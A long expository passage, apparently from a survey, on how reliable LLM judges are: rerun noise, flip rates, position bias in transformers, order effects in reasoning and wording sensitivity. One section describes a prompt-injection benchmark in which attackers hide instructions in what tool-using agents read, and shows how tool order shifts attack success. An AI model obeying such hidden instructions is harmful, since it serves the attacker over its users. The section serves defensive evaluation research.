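Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, checked this with four LLM judges on Google's cloud platform. Each judge ran at temperature zero with a fixed model version and judged every item ten times. Depending on the judge, between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the steadiest and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least steady, so a tester can't use a floor measured on another judge, even one from the same developer.

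The cause is uncertain. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result can depend slightly on the order of the additions, and that order can depend on which other requests the server is handling. Some models also use only some of their components for each request, and which ones they use may depend on the other requests too. Ayyagari treats these as hypotheses and didn't test them separately.

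The variation is also concentrated in certain items. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5% of its verdicts overall, but about 40% on the items where its verdict ever changed. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) finds a similar concentration at temperature 1, where each of two judges had flip rates above 20% on eight of 29 questions. A tester should therefore measure the floor on the same items as the edit. A floor measured on easy items would be too low for close calls, and the difference would look like an effect of the edit.

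A ranking can be stable even when individual verdicts are not. When Ayyagari used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rank ten models, the models in the top three, top five and so on were the same in all ten runs, because changes in individual verdicts largely cancelled out. With the two Claude Sonnet judges, the models in the top three or top five changed in about half of the comparisons between runs.

Low temperature can even make wording matter more. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.6-27B compare 40 pairs of answers, using 48 wordings of the instructions and both orders of the answers. They divided the probability that two verdicts on the same pair disagree into parts due to wording, order, the combination of the two, and chance variation between calls. When they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, the part due to chance fell from 0.354 to 0.006,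 while the part due to wording rose from 0.011 to 0.054.

Suppose a judge choosing between answers A and B at temperature 1 picks A 60% of the time under one wording and 40% of the time under another. Two runs disagree 48% of the time with the same wording and 52% of the time with different wordings, so the wording hardly seems to matter. At temperature zero, the judge always picks the more probable answer, which is A under the first wording and B under the second. The disagreement rate is then zero with the same wording and 100% with different wordings.

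Feng and colleagues also show how too few reruns can make a judge look sensitive when it isn't. As a control, they gave a judge identical inputs but labelled them as different wordings. The true wording effect was therefore zero, but with two calls for each label and order, the usual estimate was 0.041 because of chance variation between calls. They correct for this by measuring how often separate calls on the same input agree, and the corrected estimate was −0.005. In a comparison of two judges, Qwen3.6 looked more sensitive to wording than Gemma 3 before the correction and less sensitive after it.

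### Why a flip rate is not a bias

Suppose a judge compares two answers and gives the one listed first a bonus of b. Let d be the quality of the first answer minus the quality of the second. The judge picks the first answer if

$$d + b > 0.$$

If the tester swaps the answers, the one now listed first has a quality advantage of −d, and the judge picks it if −d + b > 0. If d + b > 0 as well, the judge picks whichever answer comes first, so the verdict flips. When the bonus b is positive, this happens if |d| < b, so the bonus decides only close comparisons.

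How often the verdict flips therefore depends on how many close comparisons the test contains. If d is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, then

$$\text{flip rate} = P(|d| < b) = 2\Phi(b/\sigma) - 1,$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

| Bonus b | Standard deviation of d | Share of pairs that flip | Share of choices that go to the first answer |
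|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 38% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 13% | 57% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 38% | 69% |

A judge with a bonus of 0.5 flips on 38% of closely matched pairs but only 13% of pairs that differ more. A judge with three times the bonus also flips on 38% of the pairs that differ more. Flip rates from different sets of items therefore can't show which of two judges is more biased. A developer could also lower a judge's flip rate just by testing it on easier pairs.

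The model has no randomness, but real judges do, so a judge with no position bias can still flip its verdict. To tell this instability apart from a directional bias, the tester has to look at which way the verdicts moved. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) studies LLM judges that look for bias in passages of text, before and after noise is added to the text. It counts changes from "neutral" to "biased" separately from changes in the opposite direction, and tests whether the two are equally common. If the added noise had no effect, the judge would be equally likely to change in either direction, so an imbalance is evidence that the noise pushes verdicts one way.

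In the company's test, 44 of the 400 labels changed after the edit. If 40 changed from "unacceptable" to "acceptable" and four changed the other way, bold type raised the acceptance rate by 36/400, or 9 percentage points. If 22 changed each way, the acceptance rate stayed the same. The average can then hide an effect that the excess flip rate would reveal, as it can when a reward model rewards padding in some answers and penalises it in others.

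One way to separate the effects is to fit a statistical model to many verdicts at once. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, use

$$\operatorname{logit}(p_{ijc}) = a_j q_i + b_j + \delta_c + \kappa_{jc} + \epsilon_{ijc}.$$

Here p is the probability that judge j gives to answer A winning on item i under condition c, and the logit is the logarithm of its odds. The condition may be the original version, the version with the answers swapped, or a version with different instructions. The term q is how strongly a panel of judges prefers A, and a is how closely this judge follows the panel. The term b is the judge's general leaning towards A, δ is the condition's effect on the whole panel, κ is the condition's additional effect on this judge, and ε is the remainder.

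The effects add in log-odds, so a condition can have the same effect on every item and still change the verdict only on the close ones. A shift of 0.5 takes a probability from 50% to 62%, but takes 95% only to 97%. The weakness of the approach is that q comes from the judges' own verdicts, so if the whole panel shares a mistaken preference, it enters q as if it were a real difference between the answers.

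### When a test finds no effect

Suppose a tester tries an edit on 60 items and no verdict changes. A judge that flips on 4.9% of such items would produce this result one time in twenty, so the test can't exclude a flip rate of almost 5%. To show that sensitivity is low, the tester needs to choose a tolerance in advance, say an excess of 3 points, and then check that the whole interval lies below it. An interval from −1 to 2 points passes, but one from −2 to 4 is inconclusive because it includes both zero and effects above the tolerance.

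Feng and colleagues developed a test of this kind for the effect of wording. They simulated judges with no wording effect on 152 items, with six wordings and eight calls for each wording and order. Their test certified that the effect was below 0.01 in 97.1% of the simulated datasets. A less precise bound never certified this with the same number of calls, so a judge may fail certification because of the statistical method used.

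The excess flip rate can also miss a real effect. Bounite and Iklassov give the example of a case that succeeds with probability 0.5 in its original version and 0.6 in another. The two versions disagree half the time, but so do two runs of the original, so the excess is zero even though the probability of success has risen by 10 percentage points.

Rerunning the edited version as well solves part of the problem. Let p and q be the probabilities of a favourable verdict on the original and the edited version. The two versions disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), two runs of the original disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the edited version disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of the two floors leaves

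$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[2p(1-p) + 2q(1-q)\right] = (p-q)^2.$$

In the example, this gives 0.50 − 0.49 = 0.01, which is no longer zero but still very small. Because the difference is squared, a shift of 10 percentage points adds only one percentage point of disagreement, while a complete reversal, from 0% to 100%, adds 100. An excess flip rate can therefore reveal a few verdicts that reverse but easily miss many that become slightly more likely to go one way. To find small shifts, the tester should compare how often each version gets a favourable verdict. On a single item this takes many runs (nearly 400 of each version for an 80% chance of telling 50% from 60%), but a shift that goes the same way on most items will show up in the overall rate.

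### Decision noninterference

Bounite and Iklassov apply these ideas to tests of whether AI agents can resist attack. The agents are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. An attacker hides an instruction in something the agent reads, and the benchmark records whether the agent obeys it. The judgement process consists of running the agent and scoring the outcome, and its verdict is either "the attack succeeded" or "the attack failed".

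Every run also depends on details that the published claim never mentions, such as the order in which the software lists the tools. The authors call these details content-free state. A system satisfies decision noninterference if, for every case c and any two states n and n′, the verdicts

$$y(c, n) \quad \text{and} \quad y(c, n')$$

have the same probability distribution. The definition doesn't require identical verdicts, so a system that varies at random can satisfy it, provided that the state doesn't change the probabilities. The name comes from computer security, where noninterference means that untrusted input cannot influence a trusted output.

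Their main example is the hash seed, a number that Python normally picks at random each time a program starts. It affects the order in which Python goes through an unordered collection. The benchmark they studied, Agent Security Bench, puts the names of an agent's tools into such a collection, so the seed can determine whether the agent sees the attacker's tool first or last.

One study ran seven agents on 400 cases. Two runs with the same seed on the same server gave identical verdicts for every agent. With different seeds, up to 17% of an agent's verdicts changed, but the share of successful attacks moved by at most 5 percentage points because most changes cancelled out. For Gemma-3-27B, 28 verdicts (7%) changed between two seeds, 14 in each direction, so its attack success rate stayed at 8.2%.

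The tool order explains the effect. When the same case was compared under two seeds, the verdict changed in 1,313 of the 15,331 comparisons in which the tool order differed, and in none of the 5,439 in which the order happened to be the same.

An evaluator who fixed the seed would get perfectly reproducible results and never discover any of this. The consequences appear when someone compares two systems. One defence against these attacks repeats the user's task after every tool result. For the agent Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the share of successful attacks by 4.5 points under one seed and 1.8 points under another. Changing the seed altered 59 of the 400 verdicts without the defence and 44 of the 400 with it. Each changed verdict can move a success rate by 1/400, so in the worst case the seed could shift the measured effect by

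$$\frac{59 + 44}{400} = 25.75 \text{ percentage points}.$$

Bounite and Iklassov credit an effect to the defence only if it exceeds this margin under both seeds, and here it falls far short.

The margin is very cautious because it assumes that every changed verdict could count against the effect. On another agent, Qwen3-32B, the same defence lowered the success rate by 18.5 and 16.0 points, while four seeds without the defence gave rates within 1.8 points of each other. The effect still failed the test because both reductions were smaller than the 21-point margin. Such a margin is sensible if someone may have picked the state to get the result they wanted, but too strict if the state was random.

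For random state, the paper instead averages over many runs. It retested the defence on Llama-3.1-8B with eight new random arrangements of the tools, using each arrangement once with the defence and once without, and fixed the analysis beforehand. The defence lowered the success rate under all eight arrangements, by 4.8 points on average (p = 0.016 after correcting for the two comparisons in that test). So the defence did have an effect, but the earlier test, with only two runs per system, couldn't separate it from the influence of the seed.

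### Average and worst case

An average over random presentations is the right summary only if nobody gets to choose the presentation. Suppose that an applicant can present a case in ten ways, and that each has an independent 10% chance of a favourable verdict. An applicant who uses one of them at random succeeds 10% of the time. An applicant who can try all ten and keep the best result succeeds with probability

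$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65.$$

How much an applicant gains by trying several presentations depends on how independent the verdicts on the same case are. If one case in ten succeeds however the applicant presents it and the rest always fail, trying all ten presentations leaves the success rate at 10%. If every case succeeds under exactly one of its ten presentations, trying them all raises the rate to 100%. The average success rate per presentation is 10% in both situations. To tell them apart, a tester has to have the same items judged under several presentations and report the share that get a favourable verdict under at least one.

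In Bounite and Iklassov's tests on Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 38.1% of attacks succeeded when the tools were in random order, compared with 48.2% when the attacker's tool came first. The average applies to an agent whose tools arrive in an arbitrary order, and the higher figure applies if attackers can choose their tool's position. Bounite and Iklassov also found that language models that authorise agents' actions may decide differently when the same evidence arrives in a different order.

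A test that samples presentations will usually underestimate the worst case. For Llama-3.1-8B, verdicts differed between two seeds in 14.2% of cases on average, but across five seeds the verdict changed at least once in 27.2% of cases. Adding seeds could raise that share but not lower it, and someone searching for a favourable presentation can try more of them than the tester did.

### Is the scoring to blame?

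Some apparent sensitivity comes from how testers score a model's answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this explains much of the evidence that language models react to the phrasing of their instructions. In many older tests, a program looks for the answer in a fixed format, or checks which of the listed options the model gives the highest probability, without reading its reply. If a new phrasing leads the model to express the same answer differently, the program may mark it wrong.

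Researchers gave seven models the same questions in 12 templates that differed in wording and answer format. They scored the results by conventional methods and also by having a second language model compare each reply with the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when the score came from the probabilities of the options, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the second model did the scoring, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The ranking of four models also became much more consistent, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, where the conventional scoring program could recognise equivalent expressions, the two methods gave similar results, so careful scoring matters more than having a language model do it.

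A test of an LLM judge can have the same fault. In an early stage of Ayyagari's study, a program failed to find a verdict in about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies, and in later runs the judge had to answer in a fixed structure. Without that structure, a tester might count an unreadable reply as a changed verdict.

But the objection mostly concerns averages. Hua and colleagues also had people check the answers to 50 questions from each of six datasets, and only 73% of the questions had the same result, right or wrong, under all 12 templates. For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, the figure was 86%, so the result changed at least once for seven of the 50 questions, even though the model's overall accuracy barely moved. Because people checked these answers, a rigid scoring program can't explain the changes. The models always took the most probable next word, which should have limited random variation,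 but without a rerun on identical input, we can't tell how much of the inconsistency in the other 27% was due to the templates.

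## The order of options, evidence and cases

A judge reads answers, weighs evidence and decides cases in some order. Swapping two answers never changes which is better, so a verdict that depends on their order is plainly an error. With evidence and cases, a verdict that depends on order may be reasonable, because shuffling an account of events can change what it proves, and the judge may learn something from one case that helps with the next.

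### Position bias in pairwise comparison

In 2023, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, documented position bias in three LLM judges by giving them pairs of similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 reached the same verdict both ways for 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Claude v1 for 24%, and all three favoured the first answer more often than the second. *Large Language Models Are Not Fair Evaluators*, from the same year, showed that with ChatGPT as the judge, simply choosing the order of the answers could make Vicuna-13B, a small open model, beat ChatGPT on 66 of 80 questions.

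The models that replaced those judges still have the bias. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that swapping the answers produced inconsistent verdicts on 25% of 1,120 pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and 76% for the older Llama 3 8B. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared Qwen3 judges of different sizes and successive releases of MiniMax's models, and found that stronger judges had less position bias but still had some. According to the review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the bias is strongest when the answers are close in quality, as one would expect if position works like a small bonus.

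The favoured position varies. *BayesJudge* (2026) counts 908 comparisons of machine-written summaries in which swapping the order exposed a bias in Claude Haiku 4.5. In 794 of them, the judge picked whichever summary came second in both orders, and in one it picked whichever came first. GPT-4o-mini also strongly favoured the second option, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash favoured it only slightly.

An LLM judge that scores one answer at a time can also have a position bias. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that if the judge's instructions list the possible scores, the order of the list affects which score it gives. The order of the criteria also affects the score, even without a list of scores.

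### How order gets into a transformer

LLM judges are nearly all transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words), represents each token by a vector, and updates the vectors in a series of layers. Within a layer, tokens exchange information through attention. Each token has a query, a key and a value, and how well its query matches another token's key determines how much of that token's value it takes in. If the rows of the matrices Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key, then

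$$\text{Attn}(X) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

Nothing in this formula refers to order. *Inverse-Free Wilson Loops for Transformers* (Chang and Chang, 2025) proves that if a matrix P rearranges the tokens, then Attn(PX) = P Attn(X), so the outputs are the same vectors in a new order. A model built only from this formula couldn't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", so designers have to add something that depends on order. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces position bias to two such additions, the causal mask and position encoding. The rest of the network treats a token the same way wherever it is.

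The causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If answer A comes before answer B, the model computes A's vectors without information from B, and B's vectors with information from A. Swapping the answers reverses this, so the vectors for both change.

The mask also favours early tokens, and the effect grows with each layer. Suppose a text has three tokens, and each divides its attention equally among itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the third token's vector comes one third from each token. But the second token's vector is already half from the first, so after two layers the third token's vector is 61% from the first token, 28% from the second and 11% from itself. After three layers, the first token's share is 79%. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that under mild conditions this share approaches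 100% as the number of layers increases, whatever the text means.

Position encoding usually has the opposite effect to the causal mask. The most common kind, rotary encoding, rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so how well they match depends on how far apart the tokens are. In practice this tends to weaken attention to distant tokens. The model writes its verdict at the end, so rotary encoding should favour the second answer, which is closer, while the causal mask should favour the first. Wang and colleagues found these opposite effects when Llama-3-8B had to answer a question from 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer.

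Real transformers also carry each token's own vector forward from layer to layer, which the three-token example leaves out. When *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) adds this to the theory, the first token no longer necessarily has all the influence. The predicted influence is often U-shaped, with the beginning and end of the text mattering more than the middle. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, these predictions of the measured influence had about 85% less error than those of simpler versions of the theory.

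These theories explain why order can matter, but they don't predict which answer a judge will prefer. If the first answer has more influence on the model's internal state, both its faults and its merits may count for more. Training must also matter, since judges with similar architectures favour different positions.

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) gives more direct evidence from interventions in 41 open models while they were judging. Each layer of these models has many parallel attention units, called heads. Switching off the few heads that contributed most to position bias reduced it by 33–54%, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen heads. Switching off heads chosen on one benchmark also reduced the bias on others by 51%. So a small part of the network produces much of the bias, but not all of it.

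### Habits attached to letters

Instructions usually label the first answer A and the second B, so a judge that seems to favour the first position may actually favour the letter A. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) tries to separate the two effects on multiple-choice questions. Shuffling the letters, so that any letter could appear in any position, barely changed the models' bias towards certain options, but removing the letters reduced it notably, which suggested that the letters were a main cause. The remaining bias was irregular and depended on the model and the task.

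*When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) calls this evidence inconclusive because the results varied so much between models. Its own experiments replaced the letters with rare symbols that have no natural order. Models still preferred some symbols to others, and the bias changed unpredictably.

A tester who swaps two answers but always labels the first one A can't tell whether a judge favours the letter A or the first position. Repeating both orders with the labels reversed gives four versions of each pair. In all four, a judge that favours the letter will pick the answer labelled A, and one that favours position will pick the answer that comes first.

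### Repeatable verdicts that depend on order

A judge can be very consistent and still decide by the order of the options. For *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) audited 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026, collecting about 541,000 judgements. They measured repeatability on identical input with a coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They defined position bias as how far option A's share of verdicts is from 0.5 when the judge sees every pair in both orders.

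Two judges in production use, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had repeatability above 0.95 (0.992 and 0.988, respectively) and position bias above 0.10 (0.192 and 0.125). Norman and colleagues call this combination a paradox, but they also explain that a judge that always chose position A would have perfect repeatability and the largest possible bias.

The bias scores are hard to interpret. If every verdict names a winner, a judge that picks the same answer in both orders gives each position one win. Only flips can then move the share of verdicts won by position A away from 0.5, and by at most half the flip rate. Qwen 3 8B flipped on 18.9% of pairs in the same benchmark, so its bias should be no more than 0.095, about half the reported figure. Ties may explain the gap, because the benchmark allows them and each one lowers A's share. If so, a judge could get a high bias score just by declaring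 many ties. The flip rates are easier to interpret, and they support the main finding.

| Judge | Repeatability, MT-Bench | Flips after swap, MT-Bench | Flips after swap, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
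| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 15.6% |

The median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench, where the task is to pick which of two chatbot answers people prefer, and 17% on JudgeBench, where the task is to pick the correct answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro instead had lower flip rates on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, perhaps because they could usually work out which answer was correct, so there were fewer close calls that position could affect.

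Qwen 3 8B and MiniMax M2.7 have similar flip rates on MT-Bench, but order accounts for more of Qwen's flips. The rate at which each judge's runs matched its own majority verdict suggests that about 1% of Qwen's verdicts and 11% of MiniMax's would flip on a rerun with the order unchanged. Subtracting this rerun floor leaves an excess flip rate of about 18 points for Qwen and 7 for MiniMax.

The audit used a single set of instructions for pairwise comparison, and Norman and colleagues switched off or restricted built-in reasoning in most of the models that have it. These models might do better or worse if they could reason at length before choosing.

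### Predicting which verdicts will flip

Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, separated the effect of order from rerun variation more cleanly, using four small judges, three Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B. On 100 pairs from JudgeBench, no judge changed any verdicts when the same order was repeated. Swapping the answers changed 19, 30, 43 or 47 verdicts, depending on the judge. With no changes in 100 repeats, the true rate of change on a rerun could still be as high as 3%, which is far too low to explain the flips.

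Finding the flips normally means judging every pair twice. Shaik and colleagues tested whether a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, could reveal a flip after one reading. They recorded the activations just before the verdict and trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict whether swapping the answers would change that verdict. The flip rate on the 534 pairs in this test ranged from 31% for the most consistent judge to 50% for the least consistent.

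Given one pair that flips and one that doesn't, neither seen in training, the probe ranked the flipping pair higher between 62% and 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Without any adjustment, probes trained on JudgeBench also scored between 69% and 85% on 1,802 comparisons from MT-Bench.

A probe might succeed just by detecting which answer the judge was about to choose. If a judge favours the first position, then its choosing the second answer suggests that it would still prefer that answer after a swap. Shaik and colleagues therefore compared the probe with a predictor that used the judge's choice, its stated confidence, the probabilities of the two verdicts and the lengths of the answers. The probe did better for all four judges, by 6 to 11 points, and it also did better when they compared only pairs on which the judge had made the same choice.

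The activations therefore contain information about how fragile a verdict is, though this doesn't show that the judge uses it. Mukherjee and Sitaram's interventions do show that some heads affect verdicts, but they don't show which individual verdicts will flip.

Flips also limit a judge's accuracy. When a verdict flips on a JudgeBench pair, one of the two verdicts is right and the other wrong, so a judge that flips on half of all pairs can't average more than 75% over the two orders. A verdict that doesn't flip can still be wrong. In Shaik and colleagues' data, the judges were right on only 60–69% of the pairs where they did not flip. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that removing position bias can even lower accuracy. On a benchmark where the more polished answer is deliberately the worse one, agreement with human labels fell from 48% to 46% once both orders counted equally, because position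 bias had been masking a bias towards longer answers.

### Evidence in any order

Evidence about a single item also arrives in some order. For an ideal Bayesian reasoner, the order makes no difference to the conclusion. Suppose a referee gives odds of 1 to 4 that a paper is sound. A successful replication is six times as likely if the paper is sound, and a missing control is a third as likely. The referee then reaches

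$$\tfrac14 \times 6 \times \tfrac13 = \tfrac12 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \tfrac14 \times \tfrac13 \times 6 = \tfrac12,$$

which is a probability of one third either way. The general reason is that conditioning on E₁ and then on E₂ gives P(H | E₁ and E₂), and "E₁ and E₂" is the same proposition as "E₂ and E₁".

The order of the evidence shouldn't change the final verdict, even when the pieces of evidence aren't independent. If two witnesses got their story from the same newspaper, whoever testifies first may multiply the odds by four, and the other will add nothing. A judge who gives less weight to the second witness in both orders is reasoning correctly. A test for order effects should therefore compare the final verdicts, not the weight each piece of evidence seemed to get.

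The result also assumes that the judge considers all the evidence. Suppose the referee rejects a paper as soon as the odds fall below 1 to 10. A referee who starts with the missing control reaches 1 to 12, rejects the paper and never reads about the replication. One who starts with the replication ends at 1 to 2 and doesn't reject it. Both update correctly at each step, but they reach different decisions because the first stops early.

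Language models can show order effects without stopping early. They tend to answer questions more accurately when the document containing the answer is at the beginning or end of the list than when it is in the middle. If only one document contains the answer and the others are irrelevant, the correct answer is the same in every order.

### Uncertain evidence

Ordinary conditioning treats evidence as certain, but a judge may get only a hint. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. If an experience changes the probability of E to q without changing what E would imply about H, then

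$$P_{\text{new}}(H) = q\,P(H \mid E) + (1-q)\,P(H \mid \text{not } E).$$

With this rule, the order can matter because the last passage read fixes the probability of E. Let E be the claim that a trial randomised its patients properly, and suppose a referee starts at 50%. The referee moves to 80% after reading a vague passage in the methods section, then back to 50% after reading an odd detail in the appendix. If the referee reads the appendix first, the probability stays at 50% and then rises to 80%. Suppose the paper's conclusion is 90% likely given proper randomisation and 10% likely otherwise. The referee then gives the conclusion a final probability of 50% in the first case and 74% in the second.

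Several philosophers have replied that this misdescribes the inputs. In the original order, the detail in the appendix cut the odds on E from 4 to 1 down to 1 to 1, dividing them by four. In the reversed order, the appendix supposedly left the odds at 1 to 1, so the referee learned nothing from it. The appendix therefore isn't the same evidence in both orders, even though the referee ends at 50% each time.

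In *A Note on Jeffrey Conditionalization* (1978), Hartry Field had proposed a remedy that describes each experience by how strongly it pushes the probability rather than by where the probability ends up. In the example, the methods section multiplies the odds on E by four and the appendix divides them by four, so the referee finishes at 50% in either order. Marc Lange (2000), in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective by Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?*, argued that Jeffrey's rule needs no repair, since reversing the order of the final probabilities doesn't reverse the order of the experiences. Carl Wagner (2002), in *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity*, showed more generally that the order of updates makes no difference if the same learning always changes the odds by the same factor.

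This answer leaves unclear what counts as the same learning. In 1980 Daniel Garber objected that, on Field's account, repeating one dim glance would eventually produce near-certainty. If each glance multiplies the odds by 1.5, ten glances multiply them by 58, even though the tenth gives the judge almost no new information. One reply is that later glances share the errors of the first, so their factors should be close to one. But then the factor depends on what the judge has already seen, so it can't be a fixed property of the experience.

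Jonathan Weisberg raised a related problem in *Commutativity or Holism?* (2009). How much someone should learn about a cloth's colour from a glance depends on whether the lamp is tinted. A person who already knows about the lamp can discount the glance, but a person who learns about it afterwards has to undo an update, and Field's rule has no step for this. A judge who learns that a witness is unreliable only after hearing the testimony faces the same task, and needs to remember how much the testimony counted.

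### When order is evidence

Sometimes order carries information. Readers normally assume that a story presents events in the order they happened, so "The engineer reported the fault. The manager approved the shipment." suggests that the manager had reason to know about the fault. Reversing the sentences suggests that the manager didn't. A judge deciding whether the manager was negligent should take this difference into account. The steps of a proof and the words of a sentence also depend on their order, so the method that Wang and colleagues propose for ignoring the order of documents preserves the order within each document.

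A tester can often separate the order of events from the order of presentation by adding dates. If the report is dated 3 March and the approval 5 March, the judge can tell which came first whichever is presented first. Any remaining effect of shuffling comes from the order of presentation.

The order of search results is less clearly irrelevant. Wang and colleagues treat retrieved documents as a set whose order should not affect the answer, but search engines usually put the documents they rate most relevant first. The order then reflects an opinion, as it does when the assistant lists her favourite answer first, and it may help a judge that can't tell which of two conflicting documents to trust.

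### Moral cases judged in sequence

Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether expertise protects people from order effects. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), they presented moral scenarios in different orders to about 320 professional philosophers, 750 academics from other fields and 1,400 people outside universities. In one scenario, someone pushes a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others. In another, someone diverts the trolley onto a side track, where it kills one person instead of five. People who judged the pushing case first tended to judge the two cases more alike than people who judged it second. The order effects were about as large among the philosophers as in the other groups.

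*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015) repeated the test with about 500 philosophers and 900 other academics. Some participants had to wait before answering and were told to consider different versions of the scenario and other ways of describing it. This didn't reduce the order effects. Philosophers who said they were experts on these issues, or had held a stable opinion beforehand, were affected as much as the rest. The wording of a version of the disease problem also affected philosophers no less than other academics.

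If there is a right answer, disagreement among philosophers already implies that many of these judgements are mistaken, whatever the order. The order effect also shows that some people would have judged the same case differently if they had met it at another point. A tester can't show this for any particular person, because someone who has answered once will remember the case. With a language model, a tester can start afresh and give the same model both orders.

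In *Ordering Effects, Updating Effects, and the Specter of Global Skepticism* (2017), however, Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood argue that changes of this sort may be reasonable learning. The pushing case might make a person notice the wrong of using someone as a means, and they may then look at the next case differently. Someone who judged the side-track case first had no chance to apply that lesson to it.

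This could justify different answers partway through the scenarios, but it is harder to apply to another result from 2012. After the scenarios, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked participants about general principles, such as whether harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. The order of the earlier cases substantially influenced which principles the philosophers endorsed. By then they had all read the same cases, so differences in what they had learned can't easily explain their different answers. An ideal Bayesian would reach the same conclusion from the same evidence in any order.

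### Order in contests

Contests that draw the running order by lot are natural experiments on whether order affects judges. In *Expert Opinion and Compensation*, the economists Victor Ginsburgh and Jan van Ours (2003) studied eleven piano finals of the Queen Elisabeth Competition in Brussels, held between 1952 and 1991. Each final had twelve pianists, who played two to an evening over six evenings. The order and timing of the performances helped to predict the ranking, and pianists who played early tended to finish lower. Because the order was drawn by lot, early and late performers should have been equally good on average, so if order had no effect, every slot should have had an average rank of 6.5.

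Ginsburgh and van Ours found that a higher rank led to more success later, whatever the pianist's ability, so a late slot helped some pianists' careers. They could separate the effect of rank from that of talent because the draw for slots affected rank but was unrelated to talent.

The draw makes this better evidence of unfairness than results from a contest whose organisers save the favourites for last, but the evidence still doesn't prove that the jury misjudged what it heard. All the finalists play a new concerto written for the contest, and the orchestra may accompany it better on Saturday than on Monday. The late performances would then sound better, and a jury asked to rank performances would be right to rank them higher, although a jury asked to find the best pianist would need to allow for the orchestra's improvement. The jury may also understand the concerto better by the end of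 the week, or may mark cautiously while it waits to hear the others. Playing recordings of the same performances to new juries in different orders would separate the jury's effect from the orchestra's.

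## Wording, formatting and length

A judge J(x, c) receives an item x and instructions that state a criterion c. Someone can edit the wording or layout of x, or the wording of c, without changing the correct verdict. For example, rewriting an essay in shorter sentences edits x, and asking whether a statement is "accurate" instead of "factually correct" edits c.

Whoever runs an evaluation writes the instructions, so a judge's sensitivity to their wording mainly threatens reproducibility. The author of an item chooses its wording, layout and length, so a judge that is sensitive to these lets authors gain from presentation. In a comparison, new instructions apply to both answers, but adding bold type to one answer can favour it directly.

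### Rewording the instructions

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured how often LLM judges change their verdicts when only the wording of the instructions changes. They gave 25 judges 880 items from four tasks. Each judge saw an item under two wordings and saw the same wording again, which gives a baseline for how often each judge changes its verdicts on each task when the wording stays the same. One pair was "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO."

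| Task | Possible verdicts | Average excess flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rate how well a summary holds together | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is factually correct | Yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Choose the answer that people preferred | A or B | 4.5 points |
| Choose the passage more relevant to a query | A or B | 3.4 points |

Seven of the 25 judges come from one developer and probably share training data and methods, so the judges aren't 25 independent observations. Bellibatlu and colleagues treated effects below 2 points as too small to matter in practice. After allowing for related judges and for testing four tasks, they could conclude that the effect exceeds 2 points for summaries and factual statements, but not for the other two tasks.

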